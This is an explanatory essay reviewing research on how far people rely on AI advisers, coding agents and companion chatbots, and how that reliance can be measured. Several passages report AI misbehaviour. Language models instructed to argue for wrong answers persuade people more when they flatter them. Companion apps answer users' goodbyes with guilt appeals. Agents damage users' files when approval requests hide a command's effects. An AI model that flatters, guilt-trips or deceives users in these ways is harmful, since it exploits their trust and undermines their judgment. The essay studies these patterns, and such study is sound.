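People who use tools sensibly should stop relying on an adviser that keeps making mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026).

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The questions were tricky, and participants in the first experiment got about half of them right.

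They then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again after each conversation. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the adviser might not always be correct.

In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant's first answer in two of those conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed, and the table gives the share of participants who then switched.

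| Experiment | Fifth question | Told the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Adviser right half the time | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | One the participant had right and was sure of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | One the participant had right and was sure of | No | 38% | – | 48% |
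| 4, AI adviser | One the participant was sure of, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | One the participant was sure of, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

#### With and without feedback

Experiments 1 and 2, with 123 and 128 students, differed only in feedback. In Experiment 1, participants learned the right answer after every conversation and relied less on advisers with worse records. In Experiment 2, nobody told them the right answers, and the adviser's record made no difference. An adviser that had been wrong all four times persuaded 89% of them, while one that had been right every time persuaded 90%.

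The students in Experiment 2 were somewhat sensitive to bad advice. In the first four conversations, when the adviser disagreed with them, those with the always-wrong adviser switched 53% of the time and those with the always-right one 83% of the time. They could sometimes defend an answer they were sure of. But either they did not conclude that the adviser was unreliable, or they did not act on that conclusion when they reached a question they knew little about.

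The students' ratings reflected the adviser's accuracy somewhat more than their behaviour did. In Experiment 2, students rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how often the adviser had been wrong. The average was 3.0 among those whose adviser was always right and 4.0 among those whose adviser was always wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been aware of the errors, but not strongly enough to change what they did. They also say people may have judged the adviser partly by how often they had followed it.

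Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, because the first two experiments had taken place at different times. It also made participants much harder to sway on the fifth question. Their own answers were right, their average confidence was 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, 48% of participants whose adviser had always been wrong still gave up their right answers, compared with 38% of those whose adviser had always been right, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

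With feedback, 67% of participants gave up a right answer because of an adviser that had been right four times. This counts as overreliance because the advice was wrong. But following it was reasonable, since the adviser had just corrected them on other questions they had been sure about. Overreliance in one case doesn't show that a person's general policy for taking advice is bad.

#### Rated 2.5 and followed by 61%

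Experiment 1 produced the result closest to the gap between what people say about AI and how much they rely on it. Participants whose adviser had been wrong in all four earlier conversations rated their likelihood of following its recommendations at 2.5 out of 7, against 4.1 for the always-right adviser. Yet 61% of those with the always-wrong adviser had switched to its answer on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues explain this with Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

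The two figures are less contradictory than they look. The survey question was how likely participants would be to follow the adviser if they "needed advice in a real situation". A student could reject its advice on a loan and still follow it on billiard balls, where a mistake had no consequences and the researchers did not pay for right answers. The statement and the act differ in context, so a mismatch between them is not surprising under Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility.

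The fifth question was also the one the participant was least sure of among either their correct or their incorrect answers, depending on the group. Average confidence was 21%. Jones and colleagues estimated how many people would have switched by chance as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence as a fraction. Someone with no confidence would switch half the time, and someone who was certain would never switch. At 21% confidence, about 40% would switch by chance, so the adviser's influence is better measured by the difference between 40% and 61%.

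Participants rated the adviser after the fifth conversation, once they had learned whether its last piece of advice was right. It was wrong for about half of them, which gave those who had just followed it a reason to rate it lower. Also, because 2.5 and 61% describe the whole group, the people who followed the adviser could mostly be those who rated it higher. To show the gap in individuals, a researcher would need to ask each person, just before the fifth conversation, how likely they were to follow the adviser on the next question.

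None of this justifies the 61%, because with two possible answers, four errors in a row are a good reason to keep one's own answer, even a weak one. Participants may have been responding to the adviser's arguments more than to the adviser. Experiment 3 gives some support to this idea. Half its participants received a one-line message stating the "correct" answer instead of a conversation. With feedback, an always-wrong adviser persuaded 6% of people through such messages and 21% through conversation, though neither figure was reliably above the 3% that the researchers expected by chance. So persuasion mostly disappeared when people knew the answer and had seen the adviser fail.

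Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in their 3,563 conversations. When an AI adviser disagreed with participants, its odds of persuading them were about two and a half times as high if its first message contained flattery, such as praise for their reasoning, even after allowing for what the participant had written first. Like the warm chatbot's emojis, flattery carries no information about the right answer. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, and they say a randomised experiment is needed to establish that it causes people to switch.

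#### People and AI as advisers

In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. The analysis covered 263 decision-makers. At the first disagreement, before either adviser had a record, 83% followed the AI and 50% followed the person. A good record then increased reliance on the AI much more than reliance on human advisers. Across the experiments, reliance on AI mostly started high and fell when people saw mistakes, rather than growing gradually as the adviser gave good advice.

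The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend answers the researchers had chosen for them, often without knowing much about the subject. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as theirs. The result might be different if the human adviser were an experienced accountant.

The findings come from short, single-session conversations, mostly with students at one American university. The advisers also deliberately tried to persuade people of falsehoods, whereas a chatbot's errors are usually unintentional. Jones and colleagues did not ask whether participants thought the adviser understood anything, as Colombatto and colleagues did in their study of advice-taking. Their experiments therefore compare people's judgments of an adviser's reliability with their behavior, but don't show how beliefs about its understanding relate to either.

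### Advice without a right answer

Moral dilemmas usually have no answer that everyone accepts, so researchers cannot calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance for them. They can only measure how much people change their judgments after receiving advice, and compare that with what people think of the adviser.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) measured reliance in three studies of everyday moral dilemmas. In the first, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both. This fits the findings of the cross-cultural preprint on moral advice described earlier.

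We suggested earlier that people might find an adviser's reasons convincing, which requires no trust in the adviser. In the third study, Landes and colleagues had a language model give good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice without reasons. This weakens our suggestion, because if the reasons had convinced people, adding good ones should have made the advice more persuasive. Absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive, which would suggest that participants were paying attention to what the model wrote.

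In the second study, participants talked to a real language model, and neither its past performance nor how trustworthy they judged it affected how much it persuaded them. Jones and colleagues found that an adviser's record did matter when participants learned the right answers. The results may differ because people rarely get such feedback on moral advice.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each response as it comes and accept it if it seems good enough. If so, a person can trust her sister more than a chatbot and still find their advice equally persuasive, because her general opinion has little effect on each decision. Her trust rating would be sincere but nearly useless for predicting whether she will take a particular piece of the chatbot's advice. To understand why the bookkeeper dropped her friend, it would be more useful to ask what she thought of the verdict when she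 read it, and whether anything would have made her reject it.

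## Measuring reliance in everyday use

In most of those experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, the participants knew they were being watched, and mistakes had no consequences. When the bookkeeper copies an answer into a client's return, a mistake can have real consequences, but nobody has already checked the answer or asked for her own answer first. Anyone studying her reliance has to use the evidence she leaves behind, and each piece covers only one step between reading an answer and acting on it.

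| Trace | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A follow-up question or objection in the chat | She doubted the answer or wanted to know its basis | Whether she checked elsewhere, and what she did next |
| A click on a source | She opened the page | Whether she read it, and whether it supports the answer |
| Text pasted unchanged | She used the system's words | Whether she read them first |
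| Edits before use | She read at least the part she changed | Whether she checked the facts or only adjusted the tone |
| Approval of an agent's action | She let the action happen | Whether she read the request and understood it |
| A standing permission to spend money or send messages | The agent can act before she sees what it will do | Whether she chose the setting, and whether she reviews the results |

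These traces are also held by different organizations. The chatbot company has her follow-up questions but not the tax return, while her employer has the return but usually not the chat.

Pasted text and edits mean little unless someone knows how good the original draft was. If the bookkeeper changes nothing in twenty drafts, she may be careless or the drafts may be fine. An employer that keeps the drafts and the final versions could ask an accountant to mark the drafts that contained errors, then compare how often the bookkeeper changed those with how often she changed the rest. If she changed one in ten of each, her edits depend little on whether a draft contains errors.

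### Questions and objections in chat logs

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for signs of doubt in 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from 98,007 conversations in two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people chose to publish from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share.

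A language model sorted the users' replies into four categories. A reply counted as checking if it asked for evidence or confirmation without offering another answer, as in "What is your source?" It counted as challenging if it disputed the answer or proposed a correction, and as accepting if the user carried on without visible doubt. The fourth category, a quarter of the replies, did not engage with a checkable claim. Of the other 368,644 replies, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer, a share Biswas and Lin call the scrutiny rate. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat.

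People did not necessarily rely on the other 71% of answers without checking them. A user who checked an answer in a book and then continued the chat counts as accepting it. But the study includes an answer only if the user replied to it. If the bookkeeper copies the answer about travel expenses and closes the window, that answer is not in the data, although this is the behavior we most want to count. The real rate of checking could therefore be higher or lower than 28.7%.

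Scrutiny in a chat can also be of little use. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that made the claim, and a user who challenges an answer may be wrong. Biswas and Lin stress that the logs record users' visible actions but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. A log can show that someone asked for a source, but not whether she thinks the chatbot understands anything.

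The rate also varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers that counted. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than writing help (5.2%). One likely reason is that broken code visibly fails, which makes it easier to notice than dull writing.

Users may also have had few sources to check. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or other authorities, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The first figure comes from a word search, and in a small audit only about two-thirds of its matches were correct, so the true share may be nearer 21%. Neither collection includes clicks on sources. A company that counts clicks on its own site should count only answers that had a link, because users who opened no source may not have been given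 one.

The model's sorting of replies has been only partly tested. One reviewer looked at 200 replies the model had labelled as checking and 200 it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. Nobody has measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

### Following advice on a quiz

Researchers can see more when the same system records both the advice and the final decision. Zheng, Hao and colleagues recorded both in *Do Students Rely on AI?* by building ChatGPT into a quiz application. In autumn 2023, students in mathematics, science, economics and public health courses at an American university used it for half an hour in sessions where they normally worked with another student. Of the 216 students assigned to the chatbot, 182 used it for at least one problem, producing 315 conversations.

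The students did not give a first answer, so the ratios from the advice experiments can't be calculated. Zheng and colleagues instead coded each conversation in four stages: whether ChatGPT was factually correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. They counted every factually wrong response as not addressing the question, so 12 combinations were possible. The table groups the counts for these combinations by the quality of the advice.

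| ChatGPT's advice | Conversations | Student followed it | Right answers among those who followed | Right answers among those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 of 131 (50%) | 35 of 81 (43%) |
| Correct but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) | 1 of 2 | 6 of 45 (13%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 of 30 (57%) | 9 of 26 (35%) |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students did not over-rely on ChatGPT, noting that students ignored good advice and then failed in 46 conversations but followed wrong advice and failed in only 13. However, ChatGPT gave good advice 212 times and wrong advice 56 times, so the two rates are nearly equal, at 22% and 23%. The students followed good advice only slightly more often than wrong advice, which suggests that they could hardly tell the two apart.

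In the last two columns, students who followed wrong advice got the right answer more often than students who followed good advice. With 30 cases, this could be due to chance or to the coding. The researchers coded 30 conversations by hand, then had another language model, GPT-4o, assign the first three labels. Its labels matched theirs on more than 85% of the hand-coded cases they had not used as examples.

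One of the study's examples shows how hard the third label is to apply. ChatGPT correctly told a student that the change in entropy is heat divided by temperature. The student answered 100/20, apparently leaving the temperature in Celsius, since another student answered 100/293. Zheng and colleagues classify this as following correct advice and failing, but they explain the example by saying that the student did not follow the advice. Both descriptions are defensible, because the student used the formula but got the temperature wrong. Anyone who codes reliance from logs will have to decide many such cases.

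The students were also new to ChatGPT, and nearly half of them used it for only one problem. The figures are a poor guide to what students do in 2026, but the four-stage method would work on newer conversations.

### Using a source they think is weak

Researchers can't tell from logs and quiz answers why people use a system they doubt. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, put this question to eight graduate students in computer science. In sessions of 60 to 75 minutes, the students compared human and AI explanations of topics in electrical engineering, such as how a diode works, and thought aloud as they chose between them. Some of the explanations were wrong. The students first saw the explanations without labels, then with labels identifying each as human or AI, which were either correct or swapped.

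In the interviews, the students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors but avoided asking them because they feared looking incompetent. They had a low opinion of AI but used it a lot. One called it "terrible at math" and added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another knew that AI made mistakes but could check its answers privately, without being judged, and admitted to using it more than was probably wise.

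This complicates the earlier convenience explanation, which predicted that the bookkeeper would ask a person if one were in the room. These students had people they could ask and often preferred not to. They liked the privacy of a chatbot as well as being able to use it late at night. A more accurate or more honest chatbot would not change either reason.

A study of eight students can show that a pattern exists but not how common it is. Pal and colleagues also inferred reliance from the students' choices in the session and their accounts of their habits, without observing them study. A student can ask a chatbot a question at 2 AM without acting on its answer, and if she distrusts the chatbot but checks what it tells her, she is not being inconsistent. Because her doubts were about its accuracy, she might still think it understands her question.

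### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, leave some of the clearest records of reliance. The agent usually asks for permission before a risky step, and the log shows whether the user approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval. The company published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to present human approval as careless.

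Most requests are to run harmless commands, so someone who read every one would still approve nearly all of them. A 97% approval rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people read the requests, a researcher has to include some they should refuse.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a practice environment where, partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what, so developers protecting their own work might do better. The change in refusals over a session is more convincing than the overall rate, because the environment was equally artificial throughout. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

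Reading an agent's request for approval is not enough if the request doesn't show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had switched to a mode that allows every action. In 31, the request was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not the command's effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do almost anything.

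Two surveys asked developers about their approvals of AI actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. That share is high partly because developers were counted if they did this for any one of the seven. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

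Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as other developers to often approve some kind of action without close review (61% against 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who knew of none (70% against 43%). That difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how many requests they approve.

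The survey contains only developers' own accounts of their knowledge and their approvals, with no observed behaviour. Those who had heard about the danger reported acting as if they hadn't, which looks like the gap. But they admitted the conflict themselves, so it can't reflect a belief hidden from them.

#### Standing permissions

A standing permission lets an agent act without asking each time. If the bookkeeper lets one pay suppliers up to £200, the limit measures her reliance in pounds, and she will probably think harder about raising it than about approving one more request. Researchers could also compare such settings with what people say they would allow. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or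 other personal information. Checking the same people's account settings would show how many kept to this.

Settings are evidence of reliance only if people chose them. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Those users chose their settings, but from 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans used the automatic check by default. A session without manual approvals may now mean only that the user never opened the settings.

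Counting only how often people approve an AI agent's actions would make experienced users look careless, when they may have replaced one kind of supervision with another. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study from February 2026, writes that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users did so more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

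### Reported use and observed use

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners believed that they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default, with some giving more than one answer. Comparing the 47.7% with Anthropic's 13.6% does not show that people overstate their care, because the practitioners and the testers were different people doing different work. Someone may read requests carefully on her own machine but click through them in a paid exercise. To show that people misreport their use, a researcher needs both a self-report and a usage record from the same person.

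In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied the use of a language model as an "oracle", which means asking it for a belief, a moral judgment or a decision on a personal question. For example, someone might ask whether a friend is jealous. Fifty-two people answered questions about their use and donated chat histories containing about 140,000 prompts. They under-reported how often they used AI this way, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the analysis of their chats.

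Differences in how people categorize prompts may explain part of the mismatch. A language model labelled the prompts using the researchers' definitions, and a participant might sincerely regard "Is he jealous?" as a request for information. But Cheng and colleagues coded cautiously, leaving out prompts in which people only described their feelings or their situation, which makes it harder to attribute the under-reporting to the labels.

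Faulty memory can also distort people's reports of how much they rely on AI. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested 184 people in two phases and reports, in its full title, that users misremember what they created with or without AI. If people can't recall which sentences were theirs, their estimates of how much AI text they paste unchanged are unreliable.

People can also misjudge what AI does for them. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that studies AI capabilities, recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, but in the results that METR (2026) now gives, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. Their mistake is a reason to be cautious about survey answers on habits that nobody timed.

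The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first. The returning developers finished tasks about 18% faster with AI and the new ones about 4% faster, though both results are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

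That refusal was a nuisance for METR, but it is also evidence of reliance. These developers turned down paid work on tasks they could choose themselves because they would have had to do half of it without AI, and few questionnaire answers require a comparable sacrifice.

Later reported speed gains are much larger. In METR's May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff estimated the smallest increase in the value of their work of any group surveyed. METR suspects its staff had the earlier trial in mind. If so, knowing that people overestimate their gains may have made them more cautious.

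### Joining a survey to the logs

Joining a short survey to chat logs is the most direct way to look for the gap in ordinary use. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people who say that a chatbot doesn't understand the expenses rules copy its answers anyway. She could ask people the second and fifth questions suggested earlier, which cover whether it understands those rules and how many questions out of 100 it would get right. She would then ask the same people to donate their chats from the past month.

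Past chats have an advantage over new ones. People wrote them before they had heard of the study, so being watched can't have made them more careful. Participants should answer the questions before they see any analysis of their chats, because people who saw such an analysis in the study by Cheng and colleagues came away intending to use AI differently.

The researcher would then pick out the conversations about expenses and count how often each person asked for a source, objected or carried on. For one or two of these conversations, she could ask the participant, "Did you use this answer? Did you look the rule up anywhere else?", since the log doesn't record either. The replies are self-reports, but each concerns a single recent conversation that the participant can reread. A random code can link the survey to the chats, so the file needs no names.

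#### Consent

People should consent to having their survey answers linked to their chats, as well as to sharing each. Someone may be happy to fill in a questionnaire and share her chats for research, yet not want anyone to compare the two. Before she agrees, the researcher should tell her that the study compares what people say about AI with how they use it. This may make some answers more guarded, but hiding the purpose would be worse because the material is so private.

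Chats also contain information about people who never agreed to be in the study. The bookkeeper's chats include her clients' expenses and a month of her friend's messages. Participants should therefore be able to remove conversations before donating, and software on their own computers could do the counting so that the researcher receives only numbers. If an employer runs the study, it should receive only group results, because staff who fear that their manager will read their chats can't freely refuse to take part and will change how they use the chatbot.

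#### Who agrees

People who donate their chats are unlikely to be typical. In the second METR trial, the missing developers were the ones who most wanted to use AI. In a study of private chats, the missing people may be those who have confided the most, and the conversations participants remove will often be the most revealing. Both would make reliance look smaller than it is. But if enthusiasts are more willing than sceptics to volunteer for a study of AI, reliance could look larger than it is.

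Suppose the researcher invites 1,000 users, 200 agree, and 60 of them (30%) show a gap between what they say and what they do. If none of the 800 who declined have such a gap, the true share is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. If all of them do, it is 860 in 1,000, or 86%. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but the researcher can't tell where it lies from the 200 participants alone.

Large samples don't solve this. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave research teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR access to analyses of about 250,000 conversations each. The conversations came only from people on its free and individual paid plans, and the coding sessions only from those who had let the company use their data to improve its products. The data excluded business accounts, so if the bookkeeper's firm pays for her chatbot, a larger sample from the same plans would still have missed her.

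Another problem with online surveys is that some of the respondents are machines. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. In five of the rejected submissions, the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model, and another contained an answer that began, "A strong survey response would be:". People who have a chatbot fill in a questionnaire about relying on chatbots are relying on one, but their answers are unusable.

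The researcher can narrow the range between 6% and 86% by learning more about the people who declined. The company behind the chatbot could compare them with the people who agreed, using facts it already holds that reveal no content, such as how many days a month they use the chatbot. She could also ask anyone who refuses the full request for less, such as answering the two questions and sharing only the number of times they asked for a source. If the people who accept only the smaller request resemble the full donors in both their answers and that number, she has some reason to think that the people who refuse both requests do too.

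## Measuring emotional reliance on chatbots that people say cannot feel or understand

The ratios from the advice experiments can't measure emotional reliance because they require a right answer. An accountant can point out a mistake that the bookkeeper copies from a chatbot into a tax return, but if she tells the chatbot about her divorce and feels better afterwards, there is no right answer to compare with. Researchers instead measure how much people feel they need a chatbot, what it replaces in their lives, and how they react when it changes or disappears.

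Some people who turn to chatbots for comfort say, without being asked, that they know they are talking to a program. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married man who had role-played a prince protected by a female knight. He uninstalled the app because he constantly thought about that world. "I know she was just lines of code," he wrote, but he still felt broken. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, quotes a user who wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him." Researchers chose these quotations, so they don't show how common it is to feel this attachment while knowing the chatbot is a program.

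### Scales, minutes and secrets

The most direct measure is a dependence scale. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with five statements, such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot." They adapted the statements from a scale about dependence on other people, and some don't fit chatbots well. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot has no intentions would find it hard to answer "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness." None of the five statements is about whether the chatbot understands or cares, so a person could get the top score and still say, without contradicting themselves, that it is only a program.

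Fang and colleagues also used an eleven-item scale of problematic use. Some items are signs of harm, such as losing sleep, hiding one's use from family and failing to cut down. But the scale also counts turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety, which may be the comfort the person wanted.

A newer scale does cover beliefs. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) measures "emotional realism", which combines feeling genuinely cared for with being willing to attribute consciousness to the AI. Someone who feels cared for but denies that the AI is conscious would get a middling score, as would someone who moderately agrees with both. Researchers would need to score the two parts separately to measure the gap.

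Time spent is easy to measure from logs, but it partly reflects how the app behaves. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps. Five responded to users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt appeals, and these tactics made people stay longer.

Fang and colleagues measured disclosure by having a language model rate how much information, thought and feeling people revealed. Messages like "I'm terrified of failing my final exam and can't sleep" received a 3 for feelings. The ratings don't capture why people confided.

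Human contact was measured with six questions about how many relatives and friends a person had recently seen or heard from, could talk to privately or could call on for help. The answers are still self-reports, but people can count friends more easily than they can judge their own dependence.

### The four-week trial

Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI recruited 2,539 American adults, of whom 981 finished the study. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked.

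On average, participants ended the study slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain either change. The clearest pattern was that heavier users had worse results, after allowing for their earlier scores. The table shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more daily use.

| Outcome | Scale | Difference with more use |
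|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 |
| Contact with people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | +0.04 |

These differences are small, and the researchers did not assign people to use the chatbot more or less, so lonely people may simply have talked to it longer. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion app.

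Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with either voice were less dependent than those with text. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the voices led people to use the chatbot longer. Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Five minutes a day was therefore below average for the engaging voice but above average for text, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the people being compared are alike. The voices' advantage also faded with longer use.

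At the end of the trial, participants who thought the chatbot was affected by their emotions and shared them were more dependent on it, but those who thought it recognised their feelings and expressed concern socialised more with people. Trust in the chatbot was more strongly related to dependence than either belief was, though the trust questions covered emotional security and warmth, which overlap with dependence. Fang and colleagues measured these beliefs last, so people may have come to see feelings in the chatbot because they had grown attached to it.

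### Emotional cues in three million conversations

The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked for emotional reliance in ordinary use. A language model checked more than three million conversations, which no human read, for 25 kinds of cue, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

The study compared a random group of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with heavy users, who had been among its top 1,000 users on at least one day. Even among about 6,000 heavy users, the majority showed most of the cues in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this small group, and a survey of a thousand random users would include few of them.

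Emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where researchers chose whether people used voice or text, voice users did not clearly show more of these cues. This suggests that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

Phang and colleagues linked survey answers to conversations for about 400 people, much as the previous section proposed. People who considered ChatGPT a friend expressed affection, sought support and attributed human qualities to it more often. But the survey did not ask whether ChatGPT felt or understood anything. The closest item was "ChatGPT displays human-like sensitivity", which, like "acts like it understands you", describes how the chatbot behaves. The prompt for detecting when people attributed human qualities to ChatGPT gives the example "You always know how to make me feel better", which people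 might say without believing that it feels or understands.

OpenAI has published the prompts, so other researchers can run them on donated chats. They could add a check for users who say outright that the chatbot does or does not understand them.

### When the companion changes

On 3 February 2023, under pressure from an Italian regulator, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. There was no comparable shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update.

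Some of these users had lost a feature they paid for, so grief doesn't explain all of the anger. Sadness was the most common emotion after the change, but not reliably more common than anger, fear or surprise. De Freitas and colleagues argue that users mourned because they felt the original companion was gone. That belief is about the companion's identity, and users could hold it without thinking the companion had a mind.

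In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It restored GPT-4o within days, after protests under the hashtag #Keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X from 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks.

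The posts describe the model in strong terms. One user said of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wrote that GPT-4o was "not just LLM, code to me", where "to me" leaves open the possibility that the user knew it was code. A farewell message began "Rest in latent space, my love", using the technical term for the numerical representations inside a model, so the writer evidently knew they were saying goodbye to a model. Others said that ChatGPT had lost its soul, but people also say that about places that have changed.

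The posts were also public appeals to a company, and Lai notes that this may have encouraged people to exaggerate their grief. Users were also angry about how OpenAI had treated them. In a much larger set of posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found 8,548 about experiences with GPT-4o and 8,787 about trust in OpenAI and its response.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 such changes on 19 platforms. Reddit posts showed immediate increases in anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal expression, and several of these were larger when a change removed more of what had sustained the relationship. Part of the overall increase comes from how the changes were selected. Unless a change cut off access completely, Do and colleagues included it only if users were already known to have reacted badly. The comparison between larger and smaller losses is therefore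 more informative than the overall increase. The increases were also measured across whole communities, so some of the rise could come from upset people who had not been posting before.

### Grief over a character

Readers cry over characters in novels while knowing that the characters never existed. The man could likewise have missed his knight without holding conflicting beliefs.

Unlike a character in a novel, a chatbot can reply to a user who mentions that her mother is ill, and perhaps ask about her mother the next day. If the chatbot becomes unavailable, she also loses a place to talk and a habit that organised her evenings, and she can grieve for these without thinking that anyone was listening.

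De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. On a scale up to 100, they rated their expected mourning at 64 for their Replika and 75 for their pet. They expected to mourn a favourite video game character less than their Replika, but their expected disappointment was not reliably different, at 70 and 75. The participants were members of Replika communities and may not have cared much about any game character. A fairer test would include people as devoted to a character as these users are to their Replikas.

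Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who grieved intensely tended to describe the companion in very human terms. Both measures came from the same posts, though, and grieving people naturally write about what they lost as if it were a person.

### Comfort without a listener

Some users seem to get comfort from a chatbot without believing its empathy is real. One person in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) said her companion's empathy "may not be genuine" but that she felt respected, which made her more willing to talk. On this view, a chatbot can help the way a diary or a song does, and saying that it is only a program doesn't make it less helpful.

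The opposing view is that these users want to be understood. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a comment on GPT-4o's removal whose writer mourns the "warmth and understanding" they had felt from it. Lee and Hahn's finding that a chatbot's sympathy seemed more helpful to people who explained its behaviour in mental terms also suggests this. If this view is right, people who deny that the chatbot understands them are relying on understanding they say it doesn't have.

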